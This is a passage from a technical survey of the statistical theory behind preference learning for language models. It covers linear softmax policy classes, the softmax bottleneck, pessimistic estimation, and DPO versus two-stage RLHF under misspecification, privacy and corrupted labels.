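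The features also limit how a policy can rank responses by log-ratio. With four responses and two features, the log-ratios of each of the six pairs are equal along a line through the origin of the parameter plane. The six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, each with its own ranking, so only 12 of the 24 rankings can occur. Moving the feature vectors generally changes which rankings occur but not how many. With d features and K responses, some rankings are impossible whenever d < K − 1. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) uses this geometry to study the output layers of language models.

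A policy may be unable to split its probability between two responses alone, even if both are corners. For example, suppose four responses are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the reference policy is uniform. The two opposite pairs have the same midpoint, so the product of the probabilities is always the same for both pairs. If (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 1/4, so the policy cannot split its answers between those two alone. Zucchet and colleagues show that, with the best possible token vectors, a layer can come arbitrarily close to an equal split among any k tokens if the vectors have at least 2k dimensions. For a large vocabulary, fewer dimensions are not enough.

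### Mixtures of policies

The geometric mixture of two linear softmax policies π_a and π_b, with parameters θ_a and θ_b, multiplies powers of their probabilities and renormalises, π ∝ π_a^λ π_b^(1−λ). Taking logarithms shows that it is the linear softmax policy with parameter λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b, so it stays in the class. An ordinary mixture, which follows π_a with probability λ and π_b otherwise, averages the probabilities and usually lies outside the class.

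With the single length feature and a uniform reference policy, every member of the class satisfies

P(medium)² = P(short) × P(long).

The member with t = 2 gives short, medium and long answers probabilities of 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867, and the member with t = −2 gives the same probabilities in reverse order. Their equal ordinary mixture has probabilities 0.441, 0.117 and 0.441. No θ gives this policy, because the squared medium probability must equal the product of the other two, and here the square is 0.014 and the product is 0.195. Their equal geometric mixture is the uniform policy. If half the users want short answers and half want long ones, and the features do not distinguish the users, no policy in the class can serve both groups by mostly avoiding medium answers.

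In their work on self-improvement, Huang and colleagues use the model's own log-probability as the reward, with no human labels. The optimal policy is then π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalised. If the reference policy is in the plain class, so is this policy, with parameter (1 + 1/β)θ_ref. The reference-weighted class contains it only if a linear combination of the features equals log π_ref up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

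### When the optimal policy belongs to the class

A linear reward guarantees a linear softmax optimum only if the policy's features can reproduce the reward. Let the reward be ω·φ(x,y), and let the plain-form policy use its own features ψ. If the reference policy belongs to the class, the optimal policy belongs to it whenever some θ satisfies

(θ − θ_ref)·ψ(x,y) = ω·φ(x,y)/β for every x and y.

Nika and colleagues assume that every reward feature is a linear combination of policy features. Under this assumption, there is a matrix M with φ(x,y) = Mψ(x,y) for every pair (x,y), and θ = θ_ref + Mᵀω/β solves the equation.

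Lemma 4.1 of the paper states the condition in terms of column spaces, but it should refer to row spaces, because the matrices have one column per prompt–response pair. For example, suppose the only reward feature is 0, 1 and 0 for short, medium and long answers, and the only policy feature is −1, 0 and 1. Both matrices have the whole real line as their column space, so the condition as printed holds. But with a positive weight on the reward feature and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy favours the medium answer, which no policy in the class does.

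The condition on row spaces is sufficient but not necessary for the optimum to belong to the class. This is because the two sides of the equation may differ by any function of the prompt, and only the actual reward has to be reproducible, not every reward that the reward features could form.

The optimal θ contains the term Mᵀω/β, so it eventually exceeds any fixed length limit as β shrinks. In the example with A, B and C, the plain-form optimum is (0.916, 0.405) + (0.5, −0.25)/β. Its length is 2.98 at β = 0.25 and 6.28 at β = 0.1, so a class with a length limit of 3 contains the first vector but not the second. Nika and colleagues recommend that DPO use a β proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The optimal θ then grows like √(n/d), so with enough data it leaves their class unless the length limit also grows. When the optimal θ is outside the class, DPO and two-stage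 RLHF may return different policies.

In the reference-weighted form, θ no longer grows this way, but the probability ratios still grow without limit as β shrinks. An assumption that bounds these ratios therefore excludes the same policies.

### The softmax bottleneck

For a single context, the last layer of a language model has the same structure as a linear softmax policy. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector of length h, and each token's score is the inner product of this vector with the token's embedding. The embeddings act as features and the hidden vector as θ. But the network computes a new hidden vector for every context, while a linear softmax policy uses one θ for all prompts. Findings about this layer therefore bear on the geometry within one prompt, but don't show that a single θ can fit many prompts.

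Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, put the scores in a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. The matrix is a product of hidden vectors and embeddings, so its rank is at most their dimension h. Subtracting each row's log-normaliser changes the rank by at most one. So if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank above h + 1, the model must be wrong on at least one context, however powerful the rest of the network is.

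"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" conjectures that natural language has a much higher rank than the few hundred dimensions then in use. It proposes averaging several softmax distributions into an ordinary mixture, which can have any rank. Averaging the scores before a single softmax gives a geometric mixture, which is still subject to the rank limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the mixture model reached a test perplexity of 54.4 with 22 million parameters, compared with 57.3 for a similar single-softmax model with 24 million. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

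A better score for the mixture is indirect evidence for the conjecture, but a direct test gave evidence against it. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 contexts from the training text of the Pythia language models and counted which tokens followed each one. A score matrix of rank 2,560, the hidden length of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fitted these frequencies much better than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, so the rank limit explains little of the models' error on this sample. It is still unknown whether this holds for many more contexts, since training involves about 300 billion predictions.

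*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) trained output layers of restricted rank on top of frozen language models. The results suggest that the output layer may limit models with short hidden vectors but is not a major limit for those with long ones.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. This is plausible because points on a circle are all corners of their convex hull. They argue that the bottleneck does more harm in training. The error signal has one entry per token, and only its projection onto h dimensions reaches the rest of the network. In five model families, this projection removed 95–99% of the signal's norm. They also trained models of about 2 billion parameters with output layers of different ranks, and the rank-4,096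 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times faster. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, published in October 2026, cites both Yang and colleagues and more recent work, and still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit on what models can represent in practice.

### Tokens that can never be ranked first

The convex-hull limit also applies to single tokens. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proved that if a token's embedding lies inside the convex hull of the vocabulary's embeddings, some token on the hull is always at least as likely. A model that always picks its most likely token would never produce the interior one. The theorem covers layers without a bias, which is a fixed number for each token that is added to its score. A bias has the same role as log π_ref in the reference-weighted form, so an interior token with a large bias can still be the most likely.

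Grivas and colleagues wrote an exact test that handles the bias and ran it on 150 published models. None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had at least one, and all 13 came from a single collection of 32 models with hidden vectors of length 512. Nearly all the unreachable tokens were stray characters or encoding artefacts, and only two were recognisable word stems, both rare. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformer language models and found no unreachable tokens.

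High dimension explains much of this. Grivas and colleagues found that with 10,000 randomly placed embeddings, unreachable tokens should disappear once the vectors have about 30 dimensions. Real models have hundreds or thousands. A policy over whole responses can have up to 10^470 feature vectors with a similar number of dimensions, which is too many to test one by one.

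## Estimating the parameters from a fixed set of preferences

Suppose the true reward is linear in the features, θ*·φ(x,y), and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A learner with n comparisons and d weights can then estimate the reward gaps on the compared pairs with a typical error proportional to √(d/n). The reward lost by the trained policy is harder to determine, because the policy may favour responses about which the comparisons provide little information.

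### From labels to a confidence ellipsoid

Let θ̂ minimise the logistic loss in the reference-weighted form, and let e = θ̂ − θ* be its error. The compared pairs enter the analysis through the covariance matrix of their feature differences,

V = (1/n) Σ_i Δφ_i Δφ_iᵀ.

The norm ‖e‖_V = √(eᵀVe) is a convenient measure of error. Its square is the average of (e·Δφ_i)² over the data, so ‖e‖_V is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps.

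To bound it, compare the curvature of the loss with the noise in its gradient. The Hessian weights each term of V by the slope σ′(θ·Δφ_i). If no reward gap exceeds R in size, every slope is at least

γ = σ′(R) = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)),

so the curvature in any direction v is at least γ vᵀVv. At θ*, the gradient g is an average of feature differences, each multiplied by the gap between a label and its true probability. These gaps average to zero and have variance at most 1/4, so the mean of gᵀV⁻¹g is at most d/(4n). Since θ̂ minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of θ*, and expanding the loss around θ* gives

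g·e + (γ/2)‖e‖_V² ≤ 0.

The error therefore satisfies ‖e‖_V ≤ (2/γ)√(gᵀV⁻¹g), which is about (1/γ)√(d/n).

Zhu and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²). Here B is an upper bound on the length of θ, and λ is a small number added to the diagonal of V to handle directions the data don't cover. For feature vectors of length up to L, the largest gap R is 2LB. The paper uses LB in its lemma on pairs and 2LB in a later theorem. The later value is correct because two vectors of length L can be 2L apart.

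The parameters within this distance of θ̂ form an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where the compared responses differ little. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose labellers compare A with C 900 times and B with C 100 times. The standard error is then about 0.07 for the first weight (true value 0.5) and 0.20 for the second (true value −0.25), so the learner can be confident that people prefer A to C, but not that they prefer C to B.

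Labellers often rank several responses instead of choosing between two. Zhu and colleagues cover this case with the Plackett–Luce model, in which a labeller picks the best response with softmax probabilities, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K responses into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. The estimate from pairs also converges to θ*, but the maximum likelihood estimate from whole rankings has a lower variance when data are plentiful.

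### Large reward gaps

The constant γ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. It is 0.20 for R = 1, 0.0066 for R = 5 and 0.000045 for R = 10. The bound on the number of comparisons grows like 1/γ², so going from R = 1 to R = 5 multiplies it by about 870.

This happens because near-unanimous labels provide little information about the size of a reward gap. In 1,000 comparisons, labellers pick the worse response about seven times if the gap is 5 and two or three times if it is 6. The bound overstates the problem because it treats every pair as if it had the smallest possible slope. Still, Zhou and colleagues note that a factor exponential in the largest reward appears in nearly all existing results on preference learning, whether the data are fixed or newly collected.

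Papers such as Nika and colleagues' avoid the problem by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two rewards then differ by at most 1, so γ can be 0.20, but the assumption also implies that labellers prefer the best possible response to the worst at most 73% of the time.

### From parameter error to lost reward

Zhu and colleagues measure a policy by its reward alone, without the KL penalty. The obvious choice is the greedy policy, which gives the response with the highest estimated reward, but it tends to pick responses whose rewards are overestimated. Add a response D to the example, with its own indicator feature and a reward of −1, and let labellers compare it with C only once. They choose D with probability 27%. When they do, the loss keeps falling as D's weight rises, so the estimate climbs as far as the length limit allows and the greedy policy answers D instead of A. This lowers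 the reward by 1.5, or by 0.4 on average, however many comparisons of A, B and C the data contain. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy can fail in this way, using a four-response problem in which its expected loss of reward is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

Their remedy is pessimism. For each policy, the learner computes the lowest average reward that any θ in the ellipsoid would give it, and then picks the policy for which this worst case is best. Comparisons reveal only gaps, so the method measures rewards relative to a fixed vector v. If f is the radius of the ellipsoid, the worst case for policy π is

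θ̂·(E[φ(x,π(x))] − v) − f ‖E[φ(x,π(x))] − v‖_{(V+λI)⁻¹}.

As long as the ellipsoid contains θ*, this number never exceeds the policy's true value, so the learner cannot overrate the policy it picks. The only possible mistake is to underrate the best policy, π_best, and the lost reward is at most

2f ‖E[φ(x,π_best(x))] − v‖_{(V+λI)⁻¹}.

With f of order √(d/n), the loss shrinks at that rate if the data cover the best policy, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For v, Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. Zhou and colleagues point out that with v = 0 the bound may not shrink as n grows, and they use the average features of a reference policy instead.

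### Covering one policy or every policy

The pessimistic guarantee needs single-policy coverage, meaning that the data must be informative about the responses of one good policy. A method without pessimism needs all-policy coverage, where the data must be informative about every policy the method might return. Zhou and colleagues find that this difference in coverage is the main difference between their bounds for pessimistic RLHF and for DPO, because DPO has no step that discounts uncertain directions. They cite a proof by Song and colleagues that standard DPO needs all-policy coverage.

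Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 comparisons are between a response with a citation and an otherwise identical one without. Suppose also that people slightly dislike citations, with a true weight of −0.1. The estimated weight has a standard error of 0.2, so it comes out positive about 31% of the time. When it does, DPO trains a policy that cites more than the reference policy, and a small β amplifies the mistake. At β = 0.1, an estimate of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a citation by 2.7. A pessimistic method that allows for two standard errors raises the citation rate only if the estimate exceeds 0.4, which happens about 0.6% of the time. However, it also lowers the citation rate, as people would prefer, only about 7% of the time.

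Zhu and colleagues offer their analysis as a rationale for the KL penalty in InstructGPT, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak to provide the missing caution. For example, a policy that gives a probability of 10% to a response whose reference probability is one in a million can have a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 1.06. With β = 0.1 the penalty is then 0.106, so an estimated reward advantage of 1.1 for that response outweighs it.

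The error of a reward model on a new policy can grow much faster than this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the root-mean-square error under the reference policy times the square root of E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. In this example, that average ratio is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the average ratio, which is the χ² divergence up to constants. Their method, χPO, replaces the log probability ratio in DPO's loss with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. They prove a guarantee under single-policy coverage for general policy classes, whereas Zhu and colleagues need a linear reward.

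Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that with a KL penalty and pessimism, single-policy coverage is enough for the gap in the KL-regularised objective J to shrink like 1/n. A lower bound shows that some dependence on coverage must remain. In a linear class, they measure the coverage of a response by φᵀM⁻¹φ, where M is the average of φφᵀ under the reference policy. Single-policy coverage is the average of this quantity over the optimal policy's responses, and all-policy coverage is its largest value over all responses. Two papers from May 2026 build on this work. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient in this setting. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL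 Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) studies the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, for which earlier analysis had reached only the slower 1/√n rate.

### Rates for DPO and two-stage RLHF

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods without pessimism, for linear rewards with d_R features and plain-form policies with d_P features. They also measure lost reward without the penalty. Leaving out coverage factors and logarithms, their bounds are

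- two-stage RLHF: √(d_R/n) + regularisation term,
- DPO: d_P/(βn) + regularisation term.

The regularisation term is at most βK, where K is the KL divergence of the best unpenalised policy from the reference policy. It arises because the policy is trained on an objective with a penalty but evaluated without one.

DPO's rate follows from the derivation of the closed-form optimum, which shows that J(π) is below its maximum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). If the features have length at most 1, the KL divergence between two linear softmax policies is at most about the squared distance between their parameters. The regression estimates βθ with a squared error of order d_P/n, so the squared error in θ is of order d_P/(β²n). (The paper's appendix has β instead of β² here, but the final rate is right.) Multiplying by β gives DPO's rate, d_P/(βn). For two-stage RLHF, the proof instead bounds the lost reward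 by the first power of the error in the estimated reward, which gives √(d_R/n).

The difference between 1/n and 1/√n therefore comes from the proofs. A two-stage policy built on a linear reward estimate also falls short by β KL(π ‖ π*), and its parameters are off by e/β, so the same argument gives d_R/(βn). Zhao and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for a method that estimates rewards first and extend it to preference data. When both methods use the same features in the reference-weighted form, they minimise the same loss and return the same policy, so neither can outperform the other.

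### Choosing β

DPO's bound on lost reward is βK + d_P/(βn). A large β keeps the policy too close to the reference, while a small one magnifies errors in the estimate. The sum is smallest at β = √(d_P/(nK)), where it equals 2√(K d_P/n). If we treat K as a constant, this β is of order √(d_P/n), as Nika and colleagues recommend. The bound is then also of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO the same dependence on n as two-stage RLHF. But K may be large for long responses. If the best response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, K is about 69.

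In the table, d_R = d_P = 100 and every unspecified constant is 1, including K and the coverage factors. The entries are bounds on lost reward, including the regularisation term, and show only how the rates behave.

| n | two-stage, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | two-stage, β → 0 | DPO, β = √(d_P/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.416 | 1.100 | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
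| 1,000,000 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

At β = 0.1, DPO's bound becomes better than two-stage RLHF's after 10,000 comparisons. With a million comparisons it is slightly better, but 0.1 of each total is the regularisation term, which more data cannot reduce. Lowering β improves both bounds far more than switching methods does. The factor of two between the last two columns isn't meaningful, because it depends on the constants.

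Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better than two-stage RLHF when n is much larger than d, but they leave out the regularisation term. They therefore compare how quickly each method approaches its penalised target, not how much reward it earns. They also conclude that two-stage RLHF does better when n is below d, which they consider usual for language models. But when n is below d and the constants are 1, both bounds exceed 1. The loss cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither bound guarantees anything. As β goes to zero, two-stage RLHF returns to the greedy policy, which is safe only if the data cover every direction well.

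The comparison of dimensions is more meaningful. With d_P = 400 and a million preference comparisons, DPO's best bound doubles to 0.04, while that of two-stage RLHF stays at 0.01. The two-stage learner has this advantage because it is given the 100 features that determine the reward. A DPO learner given those features could use them in the reference-weighted form and would also have only 100 weights to estimate. Shi and colleagues prove a different advantage for reward models when the true reward is sparse.

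### When the reward is outside the linear class

Nika and colleagues also claim that DPO handles a reward that is not linear in the reward features better than two-stage RLHF does. If the best linear fit is off by at most ε_app, two-stage RLHF loses up to an additional 2ε_app, and more data does not reduce this loss. DPO's additional loss is at most the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where π_θ* is the best approximation to the optimal policy π* in the policy class. They argue that setting β to order 1/√n makes DPO's additional loss vanish as n grows.

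The paper makes this claim in a section that assumes the optimal policy belongs to the linear softmax class. If the reference policy belongs to it too, the true reward must be linear in the policy features, up to a function of the prompt. In that case, DPO's advantage is unsurprising, because it uses the right features and the reward model does not. DPO could also have an advantage in practice if a small reward model misses distinctions that the policy can make.

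The proof in the appendix drops the assumption, but the claim then holds only if KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) stays bounded as β shrinks. In general it does not, because π* changes with β. An example is the prompt with short, medium and long answers, with a uniform reference policy, length as the only feature, and a reward of 1 for the medium answer and 0 for the others. The best policy in the class is the uniform one for every β. Its divergence from π* is 0.12 at β = 1, 5.6 at β = 0.1 and 66 at β = 0.01. Multiplying by β gives 0.12, 0.56 and 0.66, so the extra term grows as β shrinks. It approaches 2/3, the reward that the uniform policy loses by giving the medium answer only a third of the time.

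### Private and corrupted labels

Labels can reveal personal opinions, and some may be wrong or malicious. Because DPO and two-stage RLHF both reduce to logistic regression, Zhou and colleagues can treat these problems once for both methods. The privacy mechanism is again random flipping, now with flip probability q = 1/(1 + e^ε), so a smaller ε gives more privacy. Correcting for the flips multiplies the statistical error by

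c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, labellers report truthfully 73% of the time and c(ε) is 2.16, so the learner needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. At ε = 0.1 it needs about 400 times as many.

An adversary who sees the data and can corrupt a fraction α of the labels adds an error of order √α/γ that doesn't shrink as n grows. If the data cover every direction well, this error is of order α/γ instead, multiplied by a factor that depends on the quality of coverage.

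The order of the two steps also matters. If the adversary acts after the privacy mechanism, the bound on this lasting error grows by a further factor of c(ε), because the correction for random flips scales up every reported label, including the adversary's false ones. With α = 0.01 and ε = 1, √α is 0.1 if corruption comes first, and c(ε)√α is 0.22 if privacy comes first. Zhou and colleagues have only upper bounds for this gap, but they suspect that it is real under good coverage and that the factor could fall to √c(ε) otherwise. In their experiments with GPT2-large, a neural language model, corruption also did more harm when it came second.

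For DPO with only random flips, the reduction improves the known rate from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2). *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) studies private labels, evaluates policies by the KL-regularised objective, and uses a single-policy measure of coverage.

### Changing the loss

The exponentially small γ comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, so a different loss can avoid it. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) treat DPO and its variants as different losses on the same quantity, the difference h between the log-ratios of two responses. Their bound on the quality of the learned policy depends on the curvature of the loss and the coverage of the data. If h is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the variant IPO uses the squared loss (h − τ)², where τ is a fixed target.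 In the linear class, the Hessian of this loss is proportional to V at every θ, with no factor that shrinks as the reward gaps grow.

The squared loss also changes what the learner estimates. If labellers prefer the first response with probability p, the best value of h for that pair is τ(2p − 1), whereas for DPO it is the log-odds of p divided by β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward gaps of 0.5 and 5 give values of 0.24τ and 0.99τ, so a tenfold difference in reward gap becomes a fourfold difference in log-ratio. The target may therefore lie outside the linear softmax class even when the reward is linear. IPO gains better curvature at the risk of bias, which is most worthwhile when labellers are nearly unanimous.

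On a standard summarisation task, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO's squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss, and they attribute this to the squared loss's curvature. In their tests, losses that left out the reference policy's probabilities produced slightly but consistently worse policies.

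## What DPO and two-stage RLHF return when the class is too small

When the policy class is too small to contain the optimal policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF can return different policies, even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labellers' choices on the pairs they compared. Two-stage RLHF, if its reward model is accurate, picks the policy with the highest KL-regularised reward. A policy whose implicit reward predicts the choices well can still have a low KL-regularised reward, and DPO can even return a policy that earns less reward than the reference policy.

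### DPO as a projection

Suppose labellers compare responses y and y′ to a prompt n times. Write p* for the true probability that they prefer y, and p_θ for the probability that DPO predicts from the implicit reward. With unlimited data, this pair contributes

−n [p* log p_θ + (1 − p*) log(1 − p_θ)]

to the loss. The expression equals n times the entropy of p*, which does not depend on θ, plus n times d(p* ‖ p_θ), the KL divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that DPO minimises

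Σ n(x,y,y′) d(p* ‖ p_θ),

with the sum over all compared pairs. If some policy in the class reproduces every true reward gap, all the terms are zero at that policy and the counts do not matter. Otherwise some terms must stay positive, and the counts determine which. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of implicit rewards that the class can express, and the counts set the direction of the projection.

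In the linear class, setting the gradient to zero gives

Σ n(x,y,y′) (p* − p_θ)(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)) = 0.

The prediction errors only have to cancel after weighting by the counts and feature differences, so a large error on a rare pair can balance small errors on common ones.

### A reversal with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues show how bad the result can be in an example with one prompt and one parameter. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0) and has a mean reward of 2.

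This is a plain-form policy with feature values 1, −1 and 0, so response 3 lies halfway between the other two, as the medium answer did in the example about length. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. The class can therefore rank response 1 above response 3 only if it also ranks response 3 above response 2, even though response 2 is the best of the three.

These calculations use β = 10. If labellers compare only responses 1 and 3, the true gap is 1 and the implicit gap is βθ, so DPO returns θ = 0.1. The implicit gap then matches the true gap for this pair, but the policy also implies that response 3 is better than response 2 by 1, when response 2 is better by 2. The probability of the best response, response 2, drops from 0.333 to 0.301. If labellers compare only responses 1 and 2, the true gap is −1 and the implicit gap is 2βθ, so θ = −0.05. If they compare all three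 pairs equally often, the minimum satisfies σ(2βθ) + σ(βθ) = 0.694, so θ is about −0.043.

| Pairs compared | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Mean reward | KL-regularised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 and 3 only | 0.100 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| 1 and 2 only | −0.050 | 0.317, 0.350, 0.333 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
| 2 and 3 only | −0.200 | 0.269, 0.402, 0.329 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
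| all three equally | −0.043 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| best policy in the class | −0.053 | 0.316, 0.351, 0.333 | 2.018 | 2.009 |

The row for responses 2 and 3 shows a milder failure. DPO moves the policy in the right direction but too far, so the KL penalty exceeds the gain in reward and the policy scores lower than the reference policy on the regularised objective.

A dataset doesn't have to omit any pair to cause a reversal. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 shows that DPO returns a positive θ whenever

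n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃.

Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 1 and 3. For β = 1, DPO returned θ = 0.40, which made the best response the least likely of the three.

Here the probability of the best response falls and that of the second-best response rises. This differs from likelihood displacement, a known problem in which DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response but raises the ratio of chosen to rejected.

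### Why full coverage does not help

The reference policy in the example gives every response probability 1/3, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely. The reference policy therefore provides the all-policy coverage that standard DPO needs, but the example shows that this coverage isn't sufficient.

Comparing each pair more often doesn't help either, because this example has no sampling error for better coverage or more data to reduce. Multiplying all the counts by a million multiplies the whole loss by a million and leaves its minimum in the same place.

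The result depends on how often labellers compare each pair. If they compared pairs drawn independently from the uniform reference policy, the three counts would be equal and DPO would improve the policy. In this class, DPO with equal counts always shifts probability towards the better of responses 1 and 2, whatever the three rewards are. The reversal therefore requires a dataset whose pairs differ from the reference policy's own samples, as they do when developers train on a public dataset of other models' responses.

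Two-stage RLHF also has to compromise when the class is too small, but it uses different weights. Shi and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL-regularised objective equals the gradient of

−(1/4β) E[(true reward gap − implicit reward gap)²],

where both responses come from the current policy and the differentiation treats the sampling distribution as fixed. RLHF thus balances squared errors in reward, weighted by how often the policy itself gives the responses. The dataset's counts no longer matter once the reward model is accurate.

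At β = 10, the policy stays close to uniform, so the three pairs have nearly equal weight. Minimising

(−1 − 2βθ)² + (1 − βθ)² + (2 + βθ)²

gives βθ = −0.5, or θ = −0.05, with a mean reward of 2.017. The exact optimum is θ = −0.053, with a mean reward of 2.018, because the policy is not quite uniform. DPO with equal counts stops a little short of both, at −0.043, because the logistic curve flattens and the large gap between responses 2 and 3 has less influence than it would in a squared error.

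RLHF with an accurate reward also cannot reduce the mean reward below that of the reference policy. The reference policy is in the class and has zero penalty, so the best policy in the class must exceed the reference policy's mean reward by at least its own penalty.

### Preferences that no reward can fit

DPO's solution can depend on the choice of pairs because of the labellers' preferences as well as a small policy class. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that with an unrestricted policy, the solution is independent of the sampling distribution if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but can depend on it otherwise.

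Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3, each 60% of the time. The order is consistent, but no reward function produces these numbers under the Bradley-Terry model. A 60% preference requires a reward gap of 0.405, so the first two preferences imply a gap of 0.811 between 1 and 3, which corresponds to a 69% preference. A tabular policy trained only on the first two pairs therefore predicts 69% for the third. If it trains only on the two pairs that include response 3, it predicts that people are indifferent between 1 and 2.

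*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* measures this problem with the triangle-curl. It adds the log-odds of preference around a triangle of responses (1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1), squares the sum, and averages over triangles. The result is zero exactly when some reward function explains the preferences. In the example, the log-odds sum to 0.405. The paper bounds DPO's unavoidable excess loss with two terms, one for the limits of the policy class and one for the triangle-curl. A larger network can make the first term as small as desired but does not affect the second.

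*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and describes the DPO minimiser in terms of the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. The effective reward is then the log-ratio of these two distributions, and DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies. The rest of this section assumes Bradley–Terry preferences.

### Four combinations of reward and policy class

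In two-stage RLHF, the reward model class and the policy class can each be too small. Shi and colleagues compare two-stage RLHF with DPO in all four combinations, with unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score each method by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward and draw the compared pairs from the reference policy.

If both classes are adequate, both methods find the optimal policy.

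If the policy class is too small but the reward class is not, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class. DPO cannot do better than that and sometimes does worse. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three responses have rewards R, R and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the features of response 3 are the average of the other two responses' features. Raising response 1 above response 3 in log-probability therefore lowers response 2 below response 3 by the same amount. At the reference policy, the gradients from comparing 1 with 3 and 2 with 3 cancel, so DPO returns the reference policy for every R and β.

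RLHF can do better than DPO by favouring one good response and giving the other very little probability. With R = 12, β = 1 and a limit of 4 on the difference between the first two log-ratios, the best policy gives one good response 87% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Its regularised reward is 9.93, against 8 for DPO. This gap appears only when the penalty is weak relative to the reward. If R is at most 3β, the uniform policy is already the best in the class and DPO loses nothing. Gopalan and colleagues' reversal, by contrast, persists however large β becomes. They also describe the reward in Shi and colleagues' example as degenerate, because its symmetry leaves DPO at its starting policy instead of making the policy worse.

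If only the reward class is too small, DPO does better than RLHF. The same features now restrict the reward model, while the policy may be any distribution over the three responses. The two comparisons with response 3 cancel in the reward regression, so the reward model gives every response the same score and RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model and recovers the optimum. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the regularised reward is 0.96 for DPO and 0.67 for RLHF.

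When the reward class and the policy class are both too small, DPO and two-stage RLHF solve the same regression and return the same policy if the reward class equals the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. If one of these sets strictly contains the other, either method can return the better policy.

Some of the examples behind this last result are contrived. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks response 2 below response 3. RLHF still scores 0.729 against DPO's 0.667, because the wrong reward happens to move probability away from the bad response. In another, a richer reward class leads RLHF to overestimate the rewards and concentrate the policy too much, but the loss is only about five millionths of a reward unit. The examples prove that neither method is always better, but they don't show how often each would be better in practice.

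| Reward class | Policy class | Exact two-stage RLHF | Exact DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| adequate | adequate | optimal policy | optimal policy |
| adequate | too small | best policy in the class | may be worse |
| too small | adequate | may be worse | optimal policy |
| too small | too small, same implicit rewards | same policy as DPO | same policy as RLHF |
| too small | too small, one class larger | either may win | either may win |

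If judging a response is simpler than writing one, as one explanation holds, the second row may be the more common situation for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical literature, likewise says that the choice between the methods depends on the expressiveness of the models, the amount of data and the kind of misspecification.

### Where online DPO helps and where it cannot

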